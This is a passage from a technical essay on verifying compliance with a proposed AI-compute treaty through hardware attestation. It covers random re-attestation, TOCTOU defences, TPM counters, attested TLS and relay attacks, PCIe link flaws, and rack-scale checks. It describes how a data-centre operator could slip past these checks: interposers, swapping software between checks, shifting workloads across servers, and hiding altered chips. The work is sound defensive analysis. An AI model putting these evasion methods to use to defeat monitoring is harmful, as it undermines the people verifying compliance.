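This position is defensible for processors in a commercial cloud. As the Ritual engineer points out, a large Google data centre has armed guards, biometric access control, constant surveillance and six layers of physical security. Anyone fitting an interposer there would have to get the equipment past all of this, install it on a live system and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know about it, and any of them could report it.

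The provider also has a commercial reason not to steal customers' data. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google until 2025, as arguing that the technology's real purpose is to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose that data. In Glaze's view, a provider that ordered its staff to steal from customers would risk losing a business worth billions if any employee involved spoke out. On this account, memory encryption only has to deal with the attacks that guards and reputation don't already prevent, and stronger encryption for a terabyte of memory would be a heavy burden for protection that most customers already get from the building's physical security.

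Intel advises anyone relying on an attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected. It adds that owners can use the certificates they hold to show which platforms they control, which is an early form of custody endorsement.

### When the guards work for the suspect

In a treaty, the suspected party may own the data centre and employ its guards. The guards would still keep strangers out, but the person with the interposer would be a colleague assigned to use it. A technician who tampers with a cloud customer's server is usually acting against the employer's interests and has good reason to worry about witnesses, while one in a secret state programme has permission. Somebody could still inform the inspectors, and a large operation would give more people the chance, but the commercial penalty that Glaze describes would no longer apply.

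States can also pressure companies that would rather cooperate with inspectors. The essay cites national security letters, which are US government demands for records that come with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023. A company that received a comparable order to help deceive an inspector might not be allowed to disclose it.

This problem arose in blockchain networks before it arose in AI governance, because many of those networks let strangers supply the servers. Chuang and colleagues describe a gap between a technology that leaves physical security to the operator and applications that use it to avoid trusting the operator. A verification scheme that relied only on attestations from a suspected state's servers would have the same gap.

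Attestation alone doesn't show a verifier where a server is. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, and the Ritual engineer says that anyone could run it in a basement laboratory and get a TDX attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. The essay also reviews how blockchain networks responded to the 2025 attacks. Every network that published a response either already restricted who could join or began to do so, rather than continue admitting anyone with a valid attestation. Because these networks had money at stake, their decisions are fairly strong evidence that a signed report from an unknown location is not enough to trust a server.

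Guarding the building would do little against Fabricked, Mior or the attack on Milan, since a host can carry them out without opening a server. A physical interposer like DDRop has to be in place when its owner uses it, so a surprise inspection might uncover it. But an owner who has already extracted a key can remove the equipment, and an inspector who opens the server later may find nothing unusual.

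## Repeating the check and proving nothing changed in between

An inspector can request a new attestation when the last one may be out of date. This is called re-attestation, and how much it helps depends on the timing. If the inspector checks a server at nine every morning, the operator can load an unapproved program at ten, run it for twenty hours and restore the approved software before the next check. Any change that lasts less than the interval between checks can go undetected, and with a fixed schedule the operator knows exactly how long that interval is.

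Random timing takes that knowledge away. Suppose the verifier sends challenges at an average rate λ, and the time of one challenge gives no clue to the time of the next. The probability that no challenge arrives during a change lasting d is e^(−λd), so the probability of catching the change is

P = 1 − e^(−λd)

| Average rate of challenges | Two-hour change | One-day change | Seven-day change |
|---|---|---|---|
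| One a day | 8% | 63% | 99.9% |
| One an hour | 86% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A fixed schedule still has one advantage over random challenges, so a verifier could use both. A daily check at nine catches every change that lasts longer than a day, while random challenges averaging one a day miss 37% of changes that last one day.

The operator gains nothing by splitting a long violation into short ones, because the formula depends only on the total time. Twelve two-hour changes are as likely to be caught as one that lasts a full day. A forbidden training run using all of Gloria Z's 10,000-GPU site would reach the proposed treaty threshold of 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. Challenges averaging one a day would catch this about 69% of the time, and hourly challenges almost always would. A run using only 1% of the GPUs would occupy about a dozen servers for 100 days or more, and challenging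 each server once a month would reach a changed server about 40 times.

Infrequent checks can be enough to catch long violations, but only if a challenge that arrives during the change reveals it. It won't if the device returns hashes recorded at its last boot and the change came later, or if the operator can restore the original state before the answer is due. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes malware that erases itself when it detects an incoming request, so it doesn't need to know when checks are scheduled.

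How short the deadline has to be depends on how quickly the change can be undone. An operator who has sold a GPU can't get it back within the hour. An operator who started the server with unapproved software has to restart it, which usually takes minutes, so a deadline of a few seconds should be short enough. But someone who altered a program in memory may be able to undo that faster than a message can cross a network. Repeated challenges are therefore much better at catching swapped hardware and unapproved start-up software than changes in memory.

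### How old an answer can be

The verifier also needs a rule for how long to rely on each answer. The architecture that Birkholz and colleagues set out has three ways of judging freshness: synchronised clocks, nonces, and epoch IDs, which are markers that a central source sends out to start each new period. With synchronised clocks, the verifier and the relying party subtract one time from another and compare the result with a limit:

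- t(verdict) − t(signing) < limit
- t(verdict) − t(measurement) < limit
- t(use) − t(verdict) < limit

Suppose the server took its measurements at six in the morning and signed them at nine, the verdict followed within a minute, and someone relied on it at six in the evening. With a limit of one hour, the report passes the comparison with the signing time but fails the other two, because the measurements were three hours old at the verdict and the verdict was nine hours old when it was used. The limits also have to allow for small differences between clocks. A verifier can also put an expiry time in the verdict so that nobody has to guess how long it lasts.

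Timestamps are useful only if the verifier trusts the clock that produced them, and in treaty verification that clock is inside the inspected party's machine. Nonces don't require synchronised clocks, but they add a round trip, and the verifier has to remember each nonce for a while.

Epoch IDs may suit a large site better, because one broadcast can replace thousands of separate nonces. *Epoch Markers* (Fossati, Pan and Bormann, 2025), a draft internet standard, proposes a dedicated system, the Epoch Bell, to send them out. However, Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who can tamper with the markers could freeze every participant in one period. Authenticating the markers prevents this, and a connection that reveals missing or reordered messages deals with two other attacks. Neither measure stops an attacker from delaying a marker, which could lead a verifier to accept old evidence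 as fresh when the device has since been compromised. A data centre's owner normally runs its network and could easily delay messages, so nonces are probably the safer choice for a treaty.

### A record of the last change

Even a perfectly fresh report describes only the present, and the verifier may want to know about the whole period since the previous one. One approach is to have the device measure itself so often that nothing can happen between measurements. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon calculated what this would cost on a small microcontroller, the kind of chip that runs a sensor. The share of processor time left for the device's real work is

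U = C_app / (C_app + C_att)

where C_app is the number of processor cycles between measurements and C_att is the number that each measurement takes. Suppose malware needs a million cycles to arrive, do its work and erase itself. To be sure of catching it, the device has to leave fewer than a million cycles between measurements. Measuring 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second at 8 megahertz. U is then below 22%, so the device spends nearly 80% of its time checking itself. Faster malware would leave even less. Randomly spaced measurements don't avoid the problem, because the longest gap still has to be shorter than the malware's visit.

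The researchers' alternative is called RATA, for Remote Attestation with TOCTOU Avoidance. It adds a small hardware module that monitors writes to program memory, including those from components that bypass the processor. It works like this:

1. When anything writes to program memory, the module copies the current time into a protected field.
2. Software can read this field but can't change it. Any attempt to do so resets the device.
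3. When the verifier sends a nonce, the device uses its secret key to compute a keyed hash that covers the nonce and all of program memory, including the protected field.
4. The verifier checks that the hash matches the approved program, and that the recorded time is earlier than the start of the period in question.

Malware that erases itself has to write to program memory to do so, and this updates the field.

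Many cheap microcontrollers have no reliable clock, so a second version of RATA stores one of the verifier's nonces instead of a time. Suppose the verifier sends nonce N₁ on Monday, just after an engineer has installed the approved program. Because memory has changed since the last attestation, the module copies N₁ into the field, and the verifier records when the valid answer arrives. On Tuesday the verifier sends N₂. If anything has written to program memory since Monday's attestation, the module replaces N₁ with N₂ before the device computes its answer. Otherwise, the field still contains N₁. The answer therefore shows the verifier whether memory has changed since Monday's attestation, but not when any change happened.

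This version works only if the device can tell whether a request came from the verifier. Otherwise malware could make its changes, then resubmit Monday's nonce to put N₁ back in the field. The verifier must also never reuse a nonce, because that would put the old value back too.

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon define the security they want as a game. The verifier picks a starting time t₀. The adversary controls all the device's ordinary software and can request attestations at will. At a later time t₁ the adversary receives a new nonce, and wins by producing an answer that the verifier accepts for the approved memory contents M, even though

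AR(t) ≠ M for some t with t₀ ≤ t ≤ t₁

where AR(t) is what program memory contained at time t. A scheme is secure if no efficient adversary has more than a negligible chance of winning. Ordinary attestation fails this test, because the adversary can change the memory after t₀ and restore it before t₁. The researchers proved that both versions of RATA pass, provided that the attestation system underneath is secure. They also used automated tools to verify that the hardware module follows the rules on which the proof depends.

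RATA needs little extra hardware. The version with a clock needs 1.4% more logic and registers than an unmodified microcontroller, and the version without one needs 3.8% more logic and 4.8% more registers. RATA can also make attestation faster. Once the verifier has checked the contents of program memory, the device only has to attest the protected field to show that nothing has changed. On a chip with 8 kilobytes of program memory, this takes about 50 milliseconds instead of a second, according to De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices*.

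RATA depends heavily on how simple these chips are. They have roughly 64 kilobytes of addressable memory and run code only from program memory, so if program memory hasn't changed, neither has the software. An AI server loads programs into general-purpose memory all day, so a record of the last write there would always show a recent time and be almost useless. The idea might work better for a GPU's firmware, which rarely changes.

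Even on a small chip, RATA doesn't detect changes to data or an attacker who misuses existing code, and it assumes that nobody has altered the hardware. Every restart also updates the field, because someone could have reprogrammed the chip over a cable while it was off, so the verifier has to check the whole memory again even after a harmless restart.

A related design, CASU, blocks all changes to program memory except authenticated updates. It must reserve half of program memory for those updates, and ordinary software can no longer save files in program memory. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks* (Frolikov, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives these limits as reasons why some devices would still use RATA.

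### Counting restarts

Servers with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) already have a limited record of what happened between reports. *TPMS_CLOCK_INFO*, a documentation page for wolfSSL's TPM software, lists a clock, a reset count and a restart count among the values a TPM keeps. Broadly, the reset count goes up when the machine starts afresh, and the restart count goes up when it resumes from a state such as sleep or hibernation. The TPM includes both counts in the attestations it signs.

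Suppose a server's 9 a.m. report has a reset count of 41 and the expected register values. The operator restarts the server with unapproved software at 10 a.m., then with the approved software at 4 p.m. That evening, the registers have the expected values again, because a restart clears them and the approved software produces the same hashes as before. But the reset count is now 43, so the operator has to explain two restarts.

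If the counts and the registers are all unchanged, the TPM has not restarted and no component has recorded anything new. This is useful evidence that the operator has not switched software by restarting the machine. It doesn't rule out unmeasured changes in memory, which affect neither the registers nor the counts.

The counts also cover only the TPM, not the whole server. A GPU has its own firmware and start-up process, so an operator might restart or replace one without changing the TPM's count. The verifier has to assume that the TPM and the main processor always restart together, but an owner who can open the server and alter its wiring might be able to restart one without the other.

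### Keeping approved firmware in place

Baker and colleagues consider the same problem for AI chips. In their on-chip layer of verification, approved software records what the chips are used for. An operator who could remove that software between checks could run anything in the meantime, so the verifier needs evidence that the software was there the whole time. They suggest several ways to get this evidence, mostly in outline, and nobody has yet shown that any of them would withstand a state's efforts to defeat it.

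One option is to make secure boot impossible to turn off. Hardware often lets its owner disable secure boot, and Baker and colleagues think a firmware update could probably remove that ability. Vendors have tried this on earlier products, but their attempts had exploitable flaws. Secure boot accepts any firmware signed with the right key, and the chip's designer usually has that key. If the verifier doesn't trust the designer, there has to be a way to revoke the key.

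Another option is to let the owner run other firmware but make the chip record it. A hardware counter would go up by one for every clock cycle the chip ran without properly signed firmware, and nothing could turn it back. An inspector who read the same value in January and June would know that the chip had run properly signed firmware whenever it was on. The counter has to be large enough not to wrap around to its old value. At two billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would wrap around in about two seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last nearly 300 years. The counter would also have to keep its value when the power is off, or the owner could erase the evidence by unplugging the chip.

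This is probably the most attractive option for a treaty. Like RATA, it covers the whole interval without frequent checks, and ordinary changes to programs and data don't affect it. A chip could run a different training program every hour without changing the counter. However, it requires new hardware, and it shows only that the firmware had a valid signature. The counter would stay at zero even if the signed firmware had a flaw, or a harmful feature that its signer approved.

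Baker and colleagues also suggest using memory that loses its contents without power. The approved system software could count the days since it started. If the verifier saw the chip start 30 days ago and the count is now 30, the software has apparently run without a break. Alternatively, the verifier could send an encrypted password when the chip starts and ask for it back later. A restart would erase the password, and different software wouldn't have it.

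The password method fails if the owner can copy the password and put it back after a restart, much as Hristozov and colleagues' malware kept an attestation key. The owner might copy it through a flaw in the approved software or, if the password is in a server's ordinary memory, with an interposer.

The remaining options are checks from outside. The verifier could send queries at random times and require a quick attestation of the firmware. The formula gives the odds for this method. Sensors such as electricity meters could add evidence that a chip had run continuously.

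### Moving a change around a fleet

A site with thousands of machines gives the operator another way to avoid detection. Suppose an inspector checks 1,250 servers one after another over a day. The operator could run an unapproved program on servers due for a check in the afternoon, then move it at lunchtime to servers that passed in the morning. Every server would pass, even though the program ran at the site all day.

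De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon show how records like RATA's can close this gap. For each device i, the verifier knows the time Lᵢ since which its memory has been valid and the time Rᵢ of the latest request. If every device passes, the whole group was in an approved state from

max(L₁, …, Lₙ) to min(R₁, …, Rₙ)

as long as the first time is earlier than the second. Suppose three servers have been unchanged since one, two and three in the morning, and the verifier sends them requests at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20. All three were in an approved state from 3:00 to 9:00, so a forbidden program had nowhere to go during those hours. If a fourth server changed at 9:05 and passed a check at 9:30, no such period exists for the group. A program could have been on the fourth server until 9:05 and then moved to the server that the verifier had checked at 9:00.

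In a large group, ordinary maintenance would keep this common period short. If each of 1,250 servers restarted once a week, one would restart about every eight minutes. If every restart counted as a change, the verifier would have to account for each one separately.

The other solution is to check every device at the same moment. Frolikov and colleagues designed TRAIN to do this for networks of small devices that pass messages from one to the next. A request takes time to spread, so without coordination the devices nearest the verifier would attest themselves well before the farthest ones. TRAIN can run on devices that have RATA or CASU, and it has two versions.

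If the devices have synchronised clocks, the request simply includes a time at which all of them should attest. Otherwise, each device works out how long to wait from its position in the network:

wait = (H − h) × (t_request + t_hash)

Here H is the number of steps from the verifier to the most distant device, h is the number of steps from the verifier to the device in question, t_request is the time a request takes to travel one step, and t_hash is the time a device takes to check that the request is genuine. Devices near the verifier wait longest, so that in principle all devices attest at the same time. Frolikov and colleagues give the example of a network 10,000 steps deep with a delay of one millisecond per step. Without coordination, the last device would attest about 10 seconds after the first. With TRAIN, the difference falls to about a millisecond, the amount an ordinary timer might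 drift in 10 seconds. Uneven delays between devices would add to this difference.

Malware on one device could try to block requests meant for others. TRAIN therefore handles its messages and timer in a protected part of each device that ordinary software can't interfere with. The researchers built a three-device prototype and simulated networks of up to a million devices. On the prototype's 8-megahertz chips, checking a request took about 13 milliseconds and producing a report took about 30. The researchers did not try to protect against physical attacks.

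Checking an AI data centre would probably require much less precise timing. To move a training run, the operator has to copy the model to other servers and start the software there, which is likely to take minutes. The verifier could send every server its own nonce within the same second and require all the answers within a few seconds. This also avoids relying on the servers' clocks, which the operator controls.

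### The cost of checking often

A chip can sign a report quickly, but measuring a lot of memory takes time. If a server could hash 10 gigabytes a second, a terabyte would take 100 seconds, and doing this every hour would use nearly 3% of its time. The memory also must not change during the measurement. Otherwise, as De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out, malware could move from memory the device hasn't measured yet to memory it has. Small devices prevent this by running nothing else until the measurement ends, which is a problem if they control something that needs a quick response.

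Pausing a server also disrupts AI training, because the machines in a large run usually wait for one another at every step. A 100-second pause on one server can therefore hold up thousands. This is a reason to check all the servers at once, since pausing them together adds little further delay and leaves nowhere to move a forbidden program.

Frequent checks with short deadlines also produce false alarms. A verifier that challenged each of 1,250 servers once an hour would send 30,000 challenges a day. If one answer in 10,000 were late because of a network fault or a crashed server, the verifier would see three unexplained failures a day. A dishonest operator could pass off tampering as one of these failures, especially if inspectors grew used to accepting excuses. Baker and colleagues mention a stricter arrangement, offline licensing, in which chips regularly share their records and lose some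 of their functions if no confirmation arrives in time. An operator then can't gain by staying silent, but a broken connection could interrupt lawful work.

Some sites may be air-gapped, meaning physically disconnected from outside networks, which is a strong defence against the theft of AI models. Baker and colleagues note that an air gap may be incompatible with random, low-latency queries. The verifier could perhaps put a device inside the building to send the challenges and store the answers, but inspectors would then have to protect that device from the site's owner. Records that cover the whole interval between checks work better with an air gap, since an inspector can read a counter during a monthly visit.

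Frequent challenges and an unbroken record will not expose a stolen key or a relay. In a relay, the machine that answers may really have run approved firmware for months.

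## Binding the attestation to the connection and the cluster

A verifier can make a relay harder by requiring the machine that signed the report to carry on the conversation afterwards. This is binding. The device puts a new public key in its report, and the verifier then deals only with whoever has the matching private key. Between an inspector's computer and an AI server, the exchange might go like this:

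1. The inspector's computer sends a nonce.
2. Approved software in the server's trusted execution environment generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. The software asks the processor for a report that includes the nonce and a hash of the public key. The processor adds its measurements and signs the report with its attestation key.
4. The server sends the report and the public key. The inspector's computer checks the signature, certificates, nonce and measurements. It also hashes the public key and compares the result with the hash in the report.
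5. The server signs a record of the exchange with the private key, which shows that it has that key.
6. The two computers agree on session keys and encrypt everything that follows.

If the operator replaces the server during a session, the new machine doesn't have the session keys and can't continue the connection. It has to open a new one, with a new attestation. The operator then has to explain the dropped connection, whereas without the binding the swap might have gone unnoticed.

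In a relay like Parno's cuckoo attack, the suspect machine can no longer use the connection, because the private key is in the genuine machine. It can still relay every message, but it can't read any of them. That is enough for a cloud customer, whose data only the genuine machine can read. It does much less for an inspector, who could be communicating securely with a compliant server in another building instead of the suspect machine.

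Binding is more useful to an inspector if the chips need something that arrives over the connection. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026) describes a use case in which a program starts without its passwords and encryption keys, and a separate service releases them only after the program passes attestation. An inspector could send a temporary operating licence in the same way, and a machine that never received it couldn't run.

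None of this detects changes to software in memory, because the altered program still has the session keys. Mihalcea says frequent re-attestation may narrow the gap between check and use but cannot eliminate it.

### Attestation during the TLS handshake

Web browsers and most other internet software encrypt their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS). Ordinary TLS identifies the server but gives no information about the software running on it. The SEAT working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is trying to standardise attested TLS, which adds that information. According to IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, a list of the group's documents, the group had adopted only Mihalcea's statement of goals by September 2026. The protocols were still proposals from individuals.

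A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on keys. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, propose attesting during the handshake. When the server is the machine under inspection, the main messages are:

| Message | Sender | Usual contents | Addition for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
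| ClientHello | Client | A random number and the client's contribution to the session keys | The kinds of attestation the client accepts |
| ServerHello | Server | A random number and the server's contribution to the session keys | None |
| EncryptedExtensions | Server | Connection settings | The kind of attestation the server has chosen |
| Certificate | Server | The server's certificate and public key | The signed attestation report |
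| CertificateVerify | Server | A signature over the handshake so far, made with the private key | None |
| Finished | Both | A check that nobody altered the handshake | None |

In place of an ordinary nonce, the report includes a value called a binder. In simplified form,

b = F(H(ClientHello ‖ ServerHello), H(K))

where K is the server's public key and F is a function that mixes its inputs. Both sides contribute new random numbers to every handshake, so neither can force an old binder to reappear. The client calculates b for itself and abandons the connection if the report has a different value.

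Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that this cryptography only shows that the trusted execution environment has the private key, so something else must ensure that the key originated there and never left. The risk is greatest when the TLS software runs outside the environment, because a compromised host can then submit binders of its choice and collect valid-looking reports. The proposal requires the environment to check that each binder matches a key it holds, but some existing environments sign whatever value they receive. An AI server's owner controls the host, so a treaty verifier should probably insist that the TLS software runs inside the environment and is included in the measurement.

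### The dispute over relays

Muhammad Usama Sardar's group at TU Dresden opposes this design. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) describes the seven failed binding methods mentioned earlier as various combinations of the client's random values, the server's public key and a value from early in the handshake. None of them ties the report to the keys that will encrypt the application's data, because those keys don't yet exist when the server sends its report.

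This weakness affected Cocos AI, which runs AI work in trusted execution environments. According to CVEFeed's *CoCoS attested TLS is vulnerable to relay attacks*, Cocos tied its attestation report to a temporary TLS key but not to the connection, so the design relied on that key staying secret. An attacker who extracted the key could relay the session, and the client would accept the connection under false assumptions.

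The flaw entered the public CVE catalogue in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. An earlier handshake proposal was withdrawn in July, and in September the company Privasys moved its products to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues listed two remaining implementations, Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system, as vulnerable. They discovered the flaw and are campaigning against the design, so this is one side's account, but several vendors have confirmed problems in their own products.

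An owner could realistically obtain a temporary key, as TEE.fail did with signing keys on an AMD processor. Poor random numbers could also expose a key. Sardar and colleagues point to a flaw that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values while reporting success.

Sheffer and colleagues propose a binder that isn't one of the seven methods. They argue that it only has to be unique to the connection, so it doesn't matter that anyone watching the network can see both hello messages. Sardar and colleagues reply that relay attacks remain possible unless the binder includes a secret that only the two ends share.

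The argument from uniqueness seems sound if the TLS software runs inside the protected environment, because a genuine server won't request a report for a handshake it didn't take part in. If the software runs outside, the host can supply a false binder as easily as a false secret-based value. Where the software runs may therefore matter more than whether the binding needs a secret. Sheffer and colleagues say their design still needs formal validation.

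### Attestation after the handshake

The main alternative waits until the connection is open. Four of the five authors of the handshake proposal also worked on this one, Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*. It works like this:

1. The two sides complete an ordinary TLS handshake.
2. The verifier sends a request that contains a new nonce, c.
3. Each side uses c and the connection's secrets to calculate a 32-byte value, e. Nobody else can calculate it.
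4. The prover obtains a report that includes H(K ‖ e), where K is its public key.
5. The prover sends the report along with a certificate for K and a signature made with the matching private key. The verifier repeats the calculation and compares the results.

An attacker in the middle would have one connection to the verifier and another to the genuine machine. The two connections have different secrets and therefore different values of e, so a report from one fails on the other.

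The verifier can repeat steps 2 to 5 any number of times on the same connection, which suits the random checks described earlier. If attestation happens during the handshake, there is no settled way to re-attest a server, and the fallback is to open a new connection. Sardar and Dubeyko's group argues that most users need repeated attestation anyway, so attesting during the handshake adds complexity for little benefit.

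The drawback of waiting is that the connection works before anyone has checked the machine. The proposal forbids both sides from sending application data until attestation succeeds. It also forbids resuming an old session, because data could then flow before the new check finished. The application has to follow these rules, whereas the handshake version builds the check into the TLS software. At a November 2025 meeting, recorded in the IETF's *SEAT* notes, Paul Wouters asked how formal analysis could cover an application that used the connection too early. The proposal's formal analysis was still unfinished in July 2026.

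For a treaty, attestation after the handshake is probably the better choice. Inspectors would write or vet their own software, so they could make sure it waited for the result, and they'd want to check each machine many times.

Neither design works if the attestation key is stolen, because the thief can forge a report containing any binder. An owner who can read protected memory might also copy the session keys to another machine and continue the connection from there. The proxies in many data centres also break the binding between the two ends, because they end one encrypted connection and start another. *SEAT Proxies* (Ritz et al., 2026) proposes a way to bridge the two connections, but it adds another component that must be trusted.

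### Binding the GPU to its server

A secure connection to a server's processor doesn't show which GPU is doing the work. TEE.fail exploited this by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. Three standards are meant to tie a device to the server it is plugged into.

The Security Protocol and Data Model, or SPDM, lets one component authenticate another. The first component requests the second's certificate chain and sends it a nonce, and the second signs and returns its measurements and the nonce. The two can also set up an encrypted session.

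PCIe, the high-speed connection between a processor and devices such as GPUs, has its own encryption, called Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). IDE is also designed to detect changed or replayed messages. The two ends of the link can use their SPDM session to set up the keys. A GPU that someone plugs in later doesn't have those keys, so the processor should reject its traffic.

The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, or TDISP, governs when a protected virtual machine can trust a device. The part of the device assigned to that virtual machine is always in one of four states:

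| State | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Unlocked | The host can configure the device, which has no access to protected memory |
| Locked | The configuration is fixed while the virtual machine checks the device's identity, measurements and settings |
| Run | The virtual machine has accepted the device, which can now use its protected memory |
| Error | A protected setting has changed or another fault has occurred, so the device must stop trusted work and protect any confidential data |

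To leave the error state, the device has to go back to unlocked and repeat the process. A reset also ends the arrangement. TDISP nearly closes the check-to-use gap for these settings, such as the device's address ranges and link encryption, because the device can't keep running with a configuration different from the one the virtual machine checked. But the settings don't cover which AI program the GPU runs. The GPU can start a different one without leaving the run state, which it has to be able to do in normal use.

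In December 2025, CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) disclosed three flaws in the link encryption. The flaws were in the specification itself, so a product that followed it correctly could still be vulnerable.

- CVE-2025-9612: a missing check can let an attacker reorder messages without the receiver noticing, so that it uses out-of-date data.
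- CVE-2025-9613: after a request times out, the receiver can accept the wrong data as the answer.
- CVE-2025-9614: when the link changes its keys, old messages can remain in the queue and the receiver can still process them.

The third flaw is the most directly relevant to binding. Trust in a device is supposed to start afresh when the device moves from one security context to another, but AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) explains that data written under the old context could take effect in the new one.

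AMD scores each flaw at 1.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs local access and high privileges. A server's owner has both, but would still have to craft specific patterns of traffic. The flaws let an attacker feed old or incorrect data to a receiver, which is much less serious than forging an attestation. The CERT Coordination Center lists AMD and Intel as affected and NVIDIA as not affected. PCI-SIG, the industry group that maintains PCIe, has drafted a correction for future versions of the specification, and manufacturers can also apply it to existing PCIe 5 systems.

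Even without flaws, these three standards mainly protect a virtual machine from its host. The inspector gets the check results from software in that virtual machine, so it can't trust them if the processor report is forged.

### From one server to a rack

Gloria Z notes that the largest models don't fit in a single trusted execution environment. A report on a running model of that size is therefore a bundle of reports. The bundle could be large, since one NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and nine switch trays, which carry data between the GPUs.

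NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a single switch tray. Five components attest through SPDM, each with its own root of trust:

- the management controller, a small computer for remote administration
- a programmable chip called an FPGA
- the start-up firmware of the tray's own processor
- the two switch chips, which attest separately

A Trusted Platform Module separately attests the bootloaders and some firmware settings. This brings the total to six signers per tray, or 54 across the nine trays. If every GPU and processor also signs a report, the rack has at least 162 signers, not counting network cards and the compute trays' controllers.

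The verifier can collect all six reports through one interface in the tray's operating system. It can also collect five of them, the SPDM reports, through the management controller. The management controller can't forge the other components' signatures because it doesn't have their keys, but it could withhold a report or pass the verifier's request to a component in another tray. To detect a redirected request, the verifier needs a list of which certificates belong in which tray.

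One of the interfaces also makes the nonce optional, and the management controller generates one if the caller doesn't. An inspector who relied on that default would have no proof that the report was new, because the nonce would have come from the operator's own equipment.

### Compliant chips among altered ones

Even if every report in the bundle is true, the cluster may include chips that didn't send one. Baker and colleagues describe an operator who mixes compliant chips with altered ones that keep no logs. The compliant chips pass attestation and record their own work accurately, but the rest of the job goes unrecorded. If half the chips were altered, a training run of 1.8 × 10^24 operations might appear in the logs as 9 × 10^23, just under the proposed treaty threshold of 10^24.

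Baker and colleagues offer two remedies. Chips could demand certificates from their peers before exchanging data with them, or a coordinating processor could list every member of the cluster. With n chips, the number of checks is

- n(n − 1)/2 if every pair checks each other
- n if one coordinator checks every chip

Checking every pair of the 72 GPUs in a rack takes 2,556 checks, compared with 72 if each GPU is checked once. At Gloria Z's site of 10,000 GPUs, it would take nearly 50 million checks instead of 10,000. In practice, a chip needs to check only the chips it sends data to or receives data from, which may be a small fraction of the total in a large cluster.

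A coordinator adds much less overhead, but it becomes a single point of failure. If it fails, the rack may not be able to restart. If the operator extracts its key, they can sign a list that includes altered chips, and the compliant chips will accept them.

A compromise might be to use a coordinator and have each GPU also check three others at random. That would add 216 checks in a 72-GPU rack. If the coordinator had admitted one altered chip that couldn't produce a valid report, at least one of the other 71 GPUs would pick it with probability 1 − (68/71)^71, or about 95%. A group of altered chips would be even harder to hide.

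Peer checks don't expose a chip whose firmware someone altered after its measurement. Compliant chips must also apply the rule to every route by which data can leave them. If a compliant chip can write a half-trained model to an ordinary disk, altered chips can read it from there. This would be slower than a direct link, but some training methods need to exchange data only occasionally.

Altered chips that can't join a compliant cluster can still form a separate cluster. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. They divide verification into confirming that declared uses are compliant and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Certificates between chips help mainly with declared uses.

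### Parts swapped in transit

A verifier needs a source for all of these lists. Sardar and Dubeyko's draft reports that some participants in the SEAT discussions have asked how a verifier would learn the legitimate identifiers of a machine's chips. One answer is a platform certificate, a signed inventory that a manufacturer produces for a particular computer. The Trusted Computing Group's format can record the maker, model and serial number of each main part, and it links the inventory to the computer's Trusted Platform Module. A supplier that later adds or replaces a part can sign a supplementary certificate for the change.

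The US standards agency, NIST, demonstrated the idea with commercial laptops and servers in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34, 2022). The manufacturer creates the record, and the buyer compares it with the parts that arrive and can repeat the comparison while the computer is in use. A part swapped during shipping should then appear as a mismatch.

The comparison depends on how reliably each part identifies itself. A GPU with its own attestation key can answer a challenge. A memory module generally reports only a serial number from a small chip on its circuit board, so a modified module could report the number of the one it replaced. An interposer doesn't have to identify itself. Platform certificates would therefore probably detect a substituted GPU but might miss the modified memory that DDRop warns about.

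NIST's demonstration also assumes that the buyer wants to find the swapped part. Under a treaty, the buyer may be the one suspected of swapping parts, so inspectors would have to keep their own copy of the inventory and do the comparison themselves. They would also need rules for authorised repairs, since otherwise every replaced part would look like a violation.

### What the extra checks cost

In the switch tray, every certificate chain leads back to NVIDIA. A whole data centre might also depend on Intel or AMD for its processors, other companies for network cards and drives, the server's assembler for the platform certificate, and whoever certifies the TLS keys. Any of them could certify a false part. More signers also mean more firmware to keep up to date, and every update brings new reference values.

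Additional certificates don't always weaken a system. If a verifier requires valid reports from both the processor and the GPU, an attacker may have to defeat both, but only when the reports are independent. The reports in TEE.fail were not independent.

Restarts also take longer, because after a power cut each component has to attest again, each link needs new keys and each cluster needs a new membership list before training can resume. Components can do much of this in parallel, but one failure may hold up a whole rack. A site with 10,000 GPUs would have about 22,500 signers, at 162 per rack. If one check in 10,000 failed for an innocent reason, nearly nine out of ten full restarts would involve at least one such failure. The operator would then want to restart without the missing report, which could let in an altered part.

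## Vouching for who holds a machine and where it is

Even with a full set of valid reports from a rack, an inspector can't tell who can open the rack, or whether it is in a guarded data centre or a basement laboratory. A custody endorsement supplies this information in a signed statement of who physically controls a machine. The Ritual engineer thinks it should also cover protection against tampering. The verifier checks the endorsement alongside the attestation, and both must contain the same hardware identifier. Otherwise, an operator could present a guarded server's endorsement with an unguarded server's report.

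### Intel's ownership endorsement

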